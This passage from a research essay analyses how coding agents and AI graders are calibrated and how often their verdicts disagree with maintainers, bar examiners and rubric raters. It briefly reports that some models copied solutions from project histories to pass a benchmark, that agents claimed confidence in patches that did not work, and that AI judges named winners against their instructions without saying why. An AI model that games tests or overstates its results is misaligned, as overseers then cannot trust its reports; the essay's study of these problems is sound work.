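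Even these figures may be too high, because they ignore tests that are too lenient. OpenAI's own process found that lenient tests were the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers found the same in 9.4%. Any incomplete patch that passed such a test was counted as a success, which makes the agent look less overconfident than it was. If that had happened on 9 of the 100 tasks and nothing else had gone wrong, GPT's true gap would be 47 points instead of 38.

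Agents can also pass many of the broken tasks. The best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may not reflect ordinary work, however, which weakens this evidence. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* also reports that, on the older benchmark, models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to pass because they knew details that the task descriptions left out. The models that Kaddour and colleagues tested may have had less of this help.

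The share of broken tasks in their sample is also uncertain. If 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, a random sample of 100 could easily contain from 22 to 38 broken ones. Anyone with both lists of tasks could recalculate the gaps without the broken tasks and replace these bounds with a direct estimate.

Broken tasks explain even less of the poor discrimination. Suppose again that 30 of GPT's 65 failures were sound patches, and that GPT was as confident about them as about the patches that passed. A comparison between a passing patch and one of these 30 is then a coin toss, so the measured score of 0.58 mixes coin tosses with real comparisons:

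0.58 = (30/65) × 0.5 + (35/65) × A

Here A measures how well GPT's confidence separates sound patches from bad ones. Solving for A gives 0.65, and the same calculation gives 0.52 for Gemini and 0.58 for Claude. Even in the most favorable case, the reviewers were not good at recognizing bad patches.

### The same patches judged by maintainers

Repairing the tests would make coding agents look less overconfident. Replacing the tests with the judgment of a project's maintainers would probably make the agents look more overconfident, as METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) suggests. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. A PR, or pull request, is a patch proposed to a project, and merging it adds it to the project's code.

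METR had four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, the older benchmark, review 296 patches that AI models had written for its tasks. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. For the main analysis, the maintainers saw only patches that had passed the tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected. This shortcut was reasonable, since a check of 31 failing patches, covering 27 tasks, found only one task where the tests had rejected valid work.

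The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats the other 32% as noise in the reviews and divides every merge rate by 0.68 to correct for it. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, for example, METR records 50%.

Before this correction, merge rates were 34.9 points below test pass rates on average, and after it they were 24.2 points below. Those two figures imply that the average model passed the tests on about 57.6% of tasks and satisfied the maintainers on 22.7%, or 33.4% after the correction. The raw difference can therefore be split much like the overconfidence gap in the first section:

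34.9 = 24.2 + 10.7

The 24.2 points come from the difference between the two standards, and the 10.7 points from maintainers rejecting patches that meet their own standard.

This split depends on the 68% baseline, which comes from just 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate could be about 55% to 81%, which would put the difference between the standards at 16 to 30 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. It is also unclear whether the rejected human patches were acceptable. Maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, so many of the rejections were probably over small matters of taste. But a project's standards may have risen since it merged the original patch, in which case rejecting it today is not a mistake and the correction is too large. The reviewers also lacked the automated checks they normally rely on. METR also tried a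 looser rule that counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, and the raw difference was still 23.8 points.

### Broken function and poor quality

Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low (for example, it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions). These reasons have different implications for a confident agent.

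If the patch doesn't fix the problem, the tests were too lenient. The agent, the maintainer and the benchmark's designer would all agree that a fix has to work, so an agent that was confident in this patch was wrong by its own standard, and the tests missed the error. The same is true if the patch breaks something else in the project.

Rejections for quality are closer to a value disagreement. The patch works, and someone who just wants the bug fixed quickly may be happy with it, but the maintainer has to read and modify the code for years and has good reason to want it short and conventional. However, some of this disagreement probably comes from missing information. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better instructions could resolve many of the quality problems. If showing an agent the project's conventions is enough to make it write acceptable code, the agent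 lacked information and did not have different values.

Both kinds of rejection occurred, in proportions that varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its patches that passed the tests without fixing the problem. Many more of Claude Opus 4's patches had poor quality as their only fault, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

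An earlier and much smaller METR study, from August 2025, counted every fault in a patch instead of only the main one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR staff reviewed 15 of the patches, and none was ready to merge. Of the four that had passed the tests, only one failed to do what the task required. But all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four. An agent that expected all four to work would have been right about three of them, but wrong to expect any to be merged.

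### One confidence, two gaps

Neither METR study collected confidence estimates from the agents, but the merge rates allow a hypothetical comparison. An agent that performed like the average model in the 2026 study and gave each of its patches a 57.6% chance of success would be perfectly calibrated against the tests. With the same patches and the same stated confidence, it would be overconfident against the maintainers' judgments by 24.2 percentage points after METR's correction, or 34.9 points before it.

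An agent that gave 33.4% instead would match the maintainers' corrected merge rate but look underconfident by 24.2 points on the benchmark, so no single number could fit both standards. If an evaluator adjusted the agent's confidence to match the test results, a maintainer who relied on the adjusted figure would still expect far too many usable patches.

The difference between the standards may persist in newer models. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score, only 13.4%, on the hardest part of a benchmark that the company Cognition built around maintainers' standards.

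### Telling the model what counts as success

If overconfidence came mainly from mismatched criteria, telling a model the criterion should remove most of it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran an experiment that comes close to testing this, reported in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They offered each model nine contracts, one after another, each to write a short Python program. The model could accept or decline. If it accepted, it earned a dollar when the program passed all the test cases and lost a dollar when it failed any. Before deciding, it had to estimate its chance of success. It learned the result of each contract it accepted before receiving the next offer.

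Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. A well-calibrated model's estimates should therefore have averaged 50%. Every model's average was still above 50% on the ninth contract, although the rule was explicit and the models had been warned in the instructions that earlier failures were a sign of overconfidence. Some models, notably the Claude Sonnet models, became less overconfident with experience.

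Faulty tests might explain some of the failures. The unsolvable half of the contracts came from 193 tasks that every tested model had failed. As with Humanity's Last Exam, choosing questions that every model fails also selects for questions with grading errors. Even so, a model that keeps losing about half its contracts has reason to lower its estimates toward 50%, whether its code or the tests are at fault.

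The experiment also offers some evidence that the models did not misreport their confidence. Each model accepted contracts when its stated confidence was above a fairly consistent threshold and declined them when it was below. Barkan and colleagues take this as evidence that the stated figures reflect what the models expect. The evidence is limited because each model gave its estimate and then its decision in the same short reply, so a model that overstated its confidence could have made its decision match.

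In another of their experiments, ten models worked on SWE-bench Verified tasks and estimated after every step how likely they were to resolve the issue. All ten were overconfident again, this time on a question about the problem rather than the test cases. The tasks were very different from the Python contracts, so comparing the two experiments doesn't show how much the question's wording matters.

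The Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked, whereas Kaddour and colleagues saw confidence fall. One possible reason is that Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent about its own progress, while Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent inspect the work and told it to consider signs of confusion. The two studies also used different models. *Last Step Matters* (2026) also found that average confidence fell in long agent tasks, from 77% halfway through to 65% at the end, compared with a success rate of 31%.

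### Newer models

Newer models are still overconfident, especially small ones. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models to predict their success on tasks done by typing commands into a computer, such as configuring a server. Each model then attempted every task 32 times, which gives a much better estimate of its chance of success than one attempt. GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, was overconfident by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on another. Two models small enough to run on a personal computer were overconfident by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

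The clearest evidence that recent models misjudge their own work comes from simulated housework, where there is little room to dispute the grading. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight models carry out 100 tasks in virtual rooms, such as finding and eating some bread and then lying down. Each task was a list of conditions that the evaluator checked directly in the simulator, with no hidden requirements like those in SWE-bench Pro. At the end, the model reported which conditions it had met and how confident it was that this report was exactly right.

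| Model | ECE before the task | ECE after the task | Discrimination after the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

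The errors were mostly overconfidence. Because the criterion was precise and the grader almost error-free, most of this overconfidence must be the models' own misjudgment. All eight models still discriminated better than Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers. The comparison is loose, because a model here could correctly express high confidence that it had failed, while the code reviewers only estimated the chance of success.

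The models also reported after each step whether they had made progress, and again their criteria sometimes differed from the evaluator's. Yang and colleagues counted a step as progress only if it fulfilled a new condition. Some false reports were plain mistakes. One model that was supposed to eat bread ate an eggplant and reported progress with 96% confidence. In another task that called for bread, a model opened a cabinet and reported progress with 58% confidence, because opening it might help to find the bread. The evaluator marked this as wrong because the model had not found bread yet, but many people searching a kitchen would also call it progress.

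## Examiners and AI judges who read the same rubric differently

Hidden tests and answer keys usually produce the same result every time, even when that result is wrong. An essay grader has to decide how the rubric applies to what the candidate wrote, so two careful graders can agree about what an essay contains and still give it very different marks.

Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, found a clear case of examiners and AI judges reading the same rubric differently in a mock Thai bar examination. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council wrote three questions and model answers. Fifty candidates took the exam, and the examiners didn't know that eight of them were AI models. The three examiners and 26 AI judges then each graded the same 15 answers. Every grader had the question, the official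 grading regulation, the model answer and the candidate's answer. The examiners did not practice grading together first, because the researchers wanted to see how much they would differ without it.

### One answer and three readings

One question was about a company that had replaced its directors and registered the change. Before the government published the change in the Royal Gazette, two of the former directors bought 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. According to the model answer, the seller could make the company pay under Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, which protects sellers who act in good faith. A second part was about a purchase by the new directors.

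One candidate reached the right conclusion on both parts. The candidate argued that the law protected the seller because outsiders could not be expected to know about an unpublished change, but never named Section 1023/1.

For an answer with the right conclusion, the regulation allows 0–1 points if the reasoning is unusable, 2–5 if it is somewhat acceptable, 5–6 if acceptable, 7–8 if good and 9–10 if very good. It has no rule for an answer that leaves out the decisive section.

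| Grader | Score | Grade for the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | Unusable |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.5 | Acceptable |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | Acceptable |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | Acceptable |
| Examiner B | 7 | Good |
| Examiner C | 8 | Good |

Examiner A wrote that the answer omitted the decisive section and gave it "minimal credit". Examiner B noticed the same omission but considered the section "implicit but not named". The three AI judges accepted the candidate's argument and took off some credit for the missing section. This looks like a criterion mismatch, in which A fails an answer without the decisive section while B and C take off a few points. The stricter rule is defensible because a lawyer has to be able to cite the law, and the more lenient one because a lawyer who understands the principle can look up the section number.

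The regulation also requires graders to score each issue separately, which makes Examiner A's score harder to defend. The model answer gives five points to each part of the question, and Section 1023/1 matters only for the first part, so an examiner who gave nothing for that part could still have given up to five points for the second. Examiner A may have found the reasoning there unusable too, but the published comment mentions only the missing section. Some of the gap between the scores of 1 and 7 could therefore be grader error.

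The graders also agreed less about the facts than one would guess from their scores. Examiner A and Claude both wrote that the candidate had relied on Section 1023, but in the published translation the candidate cites only Section 66 by number. On another contested answer, Claude credited the candidate with an argument under Section 1023/1, while Gemini objected that the candidate had not named that section.

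### The results from 29 graders

Two other answers to the same question divided the examiners the same way. Examiner A scored the answers 1 and 2, while B and C scored them between 6 and 7.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues sorted the 26 AI judges by their average score on the three contested answers. Twenty-two averaged at least 5, which put them within a point of B's and C's range. Three averaged between 4.5 and 4.8. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, which averaged 2.3, came close to examiner A, but it still gave 5.5 to the answer described above. Larger and more expensive models were no more likely to score the answers as A did.

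These averages leave out some differences. Claude Haiku 4.5 is in the middle group, but all 15 of its scores were either 3.5 or 7.5. Eight of the 22 lenient judges averaged 6 or less, which is the range for acceptable reasoning, while B and C usually judged the reasoning to be good.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two graders and gives more weight to large differences in score. The AI judges in this table are Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro.

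| Answers | Three examiners | Three AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| The five on the refrigerator question | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| The 12 without the contested answers | 0.73 | 0.79 |

Examiners and AI judges are about equally consistent when the three contested answers are excluded. The AI judges seem much more reliable only when all 15 answers are included. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the examiners' 0.36 runs from −0.09 to 0.71.

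The AI judges' agreement also depended on the documents they shared. It fell from 0.77 to 0.57 without the regulation and to 0.47 without the model answer. The 22 lenient judges agreed less with one another, with an alpha of 0.56. The paper calls agreement on the 12 uncontested answers universal, but the AI judges' average scores on them ranged from 4.7 to 7.4, so some judges were stricter than others.

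Three examiners are too few to show how common A's reading is. If a third of Thai examiners share it, a panel of AI judges would miss a view that many candidates will encounter. If A is unusual, the AI judges are judging roughly as most examiners would.

### The most accurate judge depends on the examiner

An evaluator has to choose whose scores are correct before calling an AI judge accurate. The next table, calculated from the published scores, shows how far four AI judges' scores were from each examiner's, on average, across the three contested answers.

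| Scores treated as correct | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A's | 4.7 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Examiner B's | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| Examiner C's | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 4.8 |
| The average of all three | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

A different AI judge does best in each row. Differences of a tenth of a point are meaningless with three answers, but Nano is best under A and worst under B and C. The choice of examiner matters much less on the other 12 answers, where Claude was off by 1.25 points from A, 0.83 from B and 0.92 from C.

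Averaging the examiners' scores does not solve the problem. The average for the answer in the first table is 5.3, although no examiner gave it a score between 1 and 7. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that choosing a benchmark's AI judge by its agreement with a panel tends to favor one that interprets the rubric as the majority does.

Whether a candidate looks overconfident also depends on the examiner. Suppose an AI model had written the three contested answers and given each an 80% chance of earning at least half the points. B and C each gave all three answers at least half the points, which would make the model underconfident by 20 percentage points. A gave all three less than half, which would make it overconfident by 80 percentage points.

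### Ambiguous rubrics and vague ones

How to repair a rubric depends on what is unclear about it. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) distinguish ambiguity from vagueness in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. An ambiguous term has several separate meanings, as "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A vague term, such as "tall", has one meaning but no exact cutoff. A term can be both ambiguous and vague. People who agree that "harmful" means emotional harm may still disagree about whether a particular remark was harmful.

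The Thai regulation is both ambiguous and vague. It is ambiguous about whether a missing section makes the reasoning unusable. That question has two clear answers, and the examiners' scores fall into two groups with a wide gap between them. The Bar Council could resolve it with one sentence. The line between "somewhat acceptable" and "acceptable" reasoning is vague. Examples of essays on each side would help graders place it, but some cases would still be borderline. The difference between the middle and lenient readings of the refrigerator answer also comes mostly from vagueness, because both give partial credit for the same argument and differ over how good it is.

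Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for when a model settles on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, without the debate that people would normally have. They don't think this is always harmful, since a model often has to choose a meaning to be useful. But institutions usually have a procedure for such choices, in which named people give reasons and can be challenged. The AI judges in the Thai study had to return one grade, one score and a short justification. A judge that identified both readings had no separate way to report that its score depended on which one applied.

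### Which criteria draw the most disagreement

There is some evidence that AI judges disagree more often on criteria that call for judgment. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash check reports by three AI research systems against 931 yes-or-no criteria. The two judges gave different verdicts in 21.5% of cases. The rate was 27.9% for criteria about critical analysis, compared with 14% to 15% for criteria about listing items or going into depth. These categories are rough, based on keywords, and can overlap.

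Part of the disagreement arose because Sonnet was generally stricter than Gemini. Reports by OpenAI's research system earned 62% of the available credit from Sonnet and 77% from Gemini. If that system had predicted its own score, its overconfidence gap would have been 15 points larger with Sonnet as the judge. The comparison included no human graders, so it does not show which judge's scores were closer to those people would have given.

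The same paper compares Gemini 3 Flash with human graders on college chemistry answers. Agreement was worst on whether the student "partially explains" the relationship between potential energy and ionization energy. Gemini disagreed with the human grader on 27 of 32 answers, for a kappa of −0.39, well below chance. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute this to the known difficulty of grading partial credit.

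The list of criteria suggests another reason for the disagreements. A separate criterion gives two points for a full explanation. The eight criteria add up to nearly nine points, but the question was worth only about eight, so the human graders seem to have given the point for a partial explanation only to students who hadn't earned the two points for a full one. Gemini judged each criterion separately and so couldn't apply this unwritten rule, and a full explanation arguably satisfies the words "partially explains". About 42% of students gave a full explanation, so the rule could account for roughly half of the disagreements.

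### Whether clearer wording helps

In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether rewriting disputed criteria increases agreement among graders. They used three collections that people had already rated: news summaries (SummEval), medical conversations (HealthBench) and chatbot dialogues (USR). They broke each rubric into clauses, and five AI judges from three companies applied the clauses to a sample of items. An AI editor, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, adding examples to some of them. The editor was given the disputed items and the judges' reasons, but not the human ratings.

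Any rewriting might raise agreement just by adding detail, so as a control, the editor also rewrote an equal number of randomly chosen clauses from the rest of each rubric. The five judges then scored new items with each version.

| Collection | Change in agreement among AI judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| Medical conversations | −0.012 | −0.023 |
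| Chatbot dialogues | +0.027 | +0.005 |

The middle column shows changes in alpha compared with the original rubric. The measure of agreement with people differs between collections, so the sizes in the last column are not comparable.

Rewriting increased the AI judges' agreement on news summaries, where alpha had been 0.577 (95% interval for the increase: 0.046 to 0.092). Alpha was also 0.074 higher than with the control version, so it mattered which clauses the editor rewrote. The changes for the other two collections were below 0.05, the threshold Han and Kim had set in advance for a meaningful effect.

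Agreement with people did not detectably improve in any of the three collections. It declined for medical conversations, but given the number of comparisons, this could be due to chance. In all three, agreement was slightly lower after the editor rewrote the disputed clauses than after it rewrote the random ones, but none of these differences was statistically reliable.

Clarifying a rubric may still help. The people rated the items only under the original wording, so the experiment tested whether an AI editor could work out their interpretation from disagreements among AI judges. There is no sign that it could. A committee of Thai examiners would be in a better position, because it could decide how many marks to deduct for a missing section and tell every grader.

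Giving AI graders more of the official rubric doesn't reliably reduce their errors either. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three models mark psychology assignments from three British universities and tested different prompts on 146 of the assignments. Compared with no rubric, the university's full rubric made no detectable difference to the errors of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and increased Gemini 3 Flash's average error by 1.26 points out of 100.

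### Conventions that nobody wrote down

If human graders rely on rules that the rubric leaves out, rewording the rubric or giving an AI judge more of it won't reliably reveal those rules. This may be why most of Rao and Callison-Burch's AI judges scored work lower than people did. The difference was largest for essays by learners of English. Human raters put 36.3% of their scores in the top two of five levels, while none of the three language models or Jev's two versions put more than 4.2% there. The highest level for grammar is labeled native-like. The raters may have applied that label more generously than its wording suggests, perhaps because they were comparing the writers with other learners.

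This explanation is still speculative. Rao and Callison-Burch inferred possible conventions from the judges' errors and did not test them. One result counts against it. Perplexity's Decider, another model that returns verdicts without text, had the same written criteria and matched the human scores on the essays 51.0% of the time, while individual human raters matched the average of their colleagues 51.4% of the time. The written criteria may therefore have contained enough information, or the Decider may have learned similar conventions from its training data. Rao and Callison-Burch propose giving the AI judges sample essays for each level, and giving the same written criteria to untrained people. If the untrained people also scored the essays too low, that would suggest that the conventions are missing from the criteria.

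### How confident AI graders are

A school that uses AI graders could have teachers check only the grades the AI is unsure about, but this works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide whether students' science answers met a given criterion and state their confidence. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.14 for the four large models and 0.20 for the three small ones. The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, had an ECE of 0.10. The models' confidence was a weak guide to which grades were correct, with an average AUROC between 0.61 and 0.64 for the large models, depending on the collection. Even with the best-performing models, a school willing to accept errors in 5% of automatic grades could automate only about 11% to 20% of its grading.

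Corsi and colleagues found that the models' stated confidence contained almost no useful information. It averaged 60 out of 100 for Claude, 77 for GPT and 88 for Gemini, and each model gave its most common number in 39% to 56% of its replies. Claude's confidence was unrelated to the size of its errors. Gemini and GPT were very slightly more confident when their marks were further off, with correlations of 0.05 and 0.11.

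These findings conflict less than they seem to. Near-constant confidence can still produce a low ECE, so an ECE of 0.14 doesn't show that confidence distinguishes wrong grades from right ones. The tasks also differed in that one required a yes-or-no verdict and the other a mark out of 100.

### What counts as an error

To calculate overconfidence when models give marks out of 100, an evaluator has to decide how close to the official mark is close enough. Corsi and colleagues report how often each model gave the exact mark, came within three marks, or chose the same degree class, such as first or upper second. Subtracting each rate from the model's average confidence gives three overconfidence gaps per model, in percentage points.

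| What counts as correct | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact mark | 45 | 60 | 72 |
| Within three marks | 28 | 43 | 54 |
| The same degree class | 18 | 34 | 44 |

(These gaps are approximate, because the confidence figures come from the assignments used to try out prompts and the accuracy figures from 608 others.)

Claude's gap is two and a half times as large under the strictest definition as under the loosest. A second human marker would also have failed to match many of the official marks. Earlier studies that Corsi and colleagues cite found correlations between pairs of human markers ranging from 0.47 to 0.93. At Cambridge, the best AI model's marks had a correlation of 0.67 with the official marks, which is within that range. Each assignment had only one official mark, so the data can't show how much of the models' error a second examiner would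 have shared.

The ECE of 0.14 has a similar limitation, because Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues counted a verdict as correct if it matched a single recorded label. One of their three collections is the chemistry set with the partial-credit criterion. If a model always gave credit for a partial explanation when the student had given a full one, about 2.7% of its verdicts in that collection would count as errors for this reason alone. That is a small part of the large models' ECE of 0.15 there, but a model would probably make these errors with high confidence.

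Confident errors often occur where people disagree. Rao and Callison-Burch examined 72 of Jev's most confident errors on work that several people had rated, and the raters had disagreed with one another in 62 of them. Such splits are common on scales with several levels, so this doesn't prove that disagreement caused the errors, but it does mean that few of them were mistakes by everyone's standard. On Jev's most confident errors, other AI judges also gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. The models may share a blind spot, or an interpretation that differs from the raters'.

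An AI judge can be almost certain that the candidate who wrote the refrigerator answer never named Section 1023/1, since anyone can check. But its confidence that the answer will earn at least half the points should depend on who grades it. If each of the three examiners is equally likely to grade it, that confidence should be two-thirds. A judge that assigns a 90% probability is then overconfident by about 23 percentage points, even if it has understood the answer perfectly.

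## Rubrics that list criteria without saying how to weigh them

Graders can agree on how two answers do on every criterion and still disagree about which is better, because many rubrics don't say how much each criterion counts. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) compare two answers to the question "How can I get to campus?" Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and points out that walking is free. Answer B briefly recommends one option. The rubric has four pass-or-fail criteria.

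| Criterion | A | B | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 with the first weights, and B wins by the same margin with the second. The rubric allows both sets of weights, so two graders could follow it exactly, agree on every pass and fail, and still name different winners.

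### When a rubric supports a verdict

Pan and colleagues count a verdict as supported only if every permitted weighting favors the same answer. To test this, let xₖ be 1 if A does better on criterion k, −1 if B does better, and 0 if they are equal. The weights wₖ are never negative and add up to 1. A's lead over B is then Σₖ wₖxₖ, and the test finds the smallest and largest lead that any permitted weighting can produce:

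[ min Σₖ wₖxₖ , max Σₖ wₖxₖ ]

If both ends of this interval are above zero, the rubric supports A. If both are below zero, it supports B. Otherwise it doesn't determine a winner. In the travel example, the permitted weightings are the two in the table and everything between them, so the ends are

0.15 + 0.15 − 0.35 − 0.35 = −0.40

0.35 + 0.35 − 0.15 − 0.15 = +0.40

The interval runs from −0.40 to +0.40, and neither answer has support. An extra rule about the weights could determine which answer wins. If the first two criteria had to carry at least 60% of the weight, A's lead would be at least 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, and A would win under every remaining weighting.

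If a rubric sets no limits on the weights except that every criterion must count for something, it supports one answer over another only if that answer dominates. An answer dominates if it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. When each answer is ahead on some criterion, the rubric doesn't determine which is better. This test assumes that strengths on one criterion can make up for weaknesses on another, so a rubric that fails any dangerous answer, whatever its other merits, needs a separate rule.

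### Judges that picked a winner anyway

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test whether AI judges respect these limits. It contains 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks, such as saying whether 66 or 11 is larger. Its five criteria are correctness, completeness, format, length and the use of a required word. In one pair, both answers are correct, but one leaves out a required check and the other exceeds the word limit.

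In the main test, the judges saw only a list of which answer was ahead on each criterion, not the answers themselves, so they couldn't misread the answers. Their instructions were to name the dominant answer if there was one, to reply "underdetermined" if the criteria conflicted, and not to use weights, priorities or majority voting.

Six models, running without step-by-step reasoning, correctly handled all 2,855 control pairs, in which one answer dominated or the two were equal. On the other 1,345 pairs, where the criteria conflicted, every model sometimes picked a winner.

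| Model | Picked a winner (%) | Picked the same answer after a swap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 81.1 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7 | 5.4 |
| Phi-4-14B | 22.4 | 12.3 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 17.6 | 4.6 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10.4 | 7.6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.8 | 0.0 |

The last column comes from repeating the test with the two answers in the opposite order. Of the 2,233 winners the models originally picked, they picked only 577 again after the swap. GLM-4-9B chose whichever answer came first on 766 pairs, which looks more like position bias than a judgment about what matters.

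In all 577 surviving choices, the models picked the answer that was ahead on more criteria, as if they had used the majority rule they had been told not to use. Pan and colleagues note that this describes the models' output, not how they reached it. The lists also left out the names of the criteria, so a model could not favor correctness over format, for example, and had little basis for choosing except the count.

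Reasoning almost eliminated these violations. Three models judged every possible pattern of five comparisons, in several formats, with and without reasoning. They picked unsupported winners in 2,075 of 9,720 judgments (21%) without reasoning and in 2 of 9,720 with it. With reasoning on, they also passed all the controls, so they weren't just calling every case underdetermined.

But a judge that follows a rule perfectly still needs one. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol the full text of 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders. When the instructions included the rule, it never picked a winner. When they left the weighing open, it picked one in 176 of 400 cases (44%). In 119 cases, or 29.8% of the 400, it didn't say why the winner's strengths outweighed its weaknesses. Pan and colleagues call this "silent value completion". (They also changed the output format between the two conditions,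 which may have affected the results.)

GPT-6.1 Sol seems to have counted criteria too. When one answer was ahead on more criteria, the model named a winner in 73% of cases, and it always chose that answer. When the count was tied, it named a winner in only 6% of cases. Nobody had told it not to count here, and AI judges that use rubrics typically give every criterion the same weight by default, according to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026). Users can mistake the verdict for a finding about the answers alone, when it also depends on the choice to weight the criteria equally.

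*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example in which equal weights rank an answer that gets the capital of France wrong above one that correctly says Paris, because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing. Equal weights also make the result depend on how the rubric's author divided the list. In the travel example, equal weights produce a tie, but B would have won if the author had split "selects one option" into two overlapping criteria.

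### Disagreement over scores and over weights

People who prefer different answers may be weighing the criteria differently or scoring the answers differently on the same criteria. Pan and colleagues studied differences in scoring using MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compared each pair of AI answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, then said which answer they preferred overall.

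Pan and colleagues first used each rater's own scores to find the dominant answer and checked it against that rater's overall preference. They then replaced the scores with the average of the other three raters' scores, keeping the rule and the overall preference the same. In a further test, they used just one other rater's scores.

| Scores used | Disagreement on 2,707 judgments (%) | Disagreement on 2,175 judgments (%) |
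|---|---|---|
| The rater's own | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The average of three others | 28.8 | 27.1 |
| One other rater's | – | 29.9 |

Disagreement rose from 0.6% of judgments (16) to 28.8% (780). Averaging didn't cause the increase, since the result was about as bad with one other person's scores (last row).

The 0.6% means that people rarely prefer an answer that they themselves scored as worse, and the 28.8% shows how much their scores differ. Neither figure measures disagreement over how to weigh the criteria, because the comparison includes only cases in which one answer dominated, and any positive weights would have picked the same winner in those cases.

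Another figure from the same data better supports the idea that scores matter more than weights. The rater's own scores had no dominant answer in only 246 (7%) of 3,515 clear overall preferences, so with those scores fixed, different weights could have changed the winner in at most those cases. People may well differ more in how they score each criterion than in how they combine the scores, at least with these three criteria.

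Weights do seem to matter when criteria conflict, though. In 23 of Pan and colleagues' pairs, all four raters agreed about which answer was better on each criterion, and each answer was better on at least one. Raters still preferred opposite answers on seven of these pairs, and on four of the seven this happened even among raters who had given identical scores. It never happened on the 50 pairs without a conflict. This is the clearest sign in the data that people weigh the same merits differently, although 23 pairs is a small sample and the raters may have cared about something the three criteria leave out.

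AI judges also score differently from people. GPT-6.1 Sol judged the same 23 pairs with the rule in its instructions and returned 45 valid verdicts. It always applied the rule correctly to its own scores, but it named a winner in 16 verdicts because its scores showed no conflict where the four raters had seen one.

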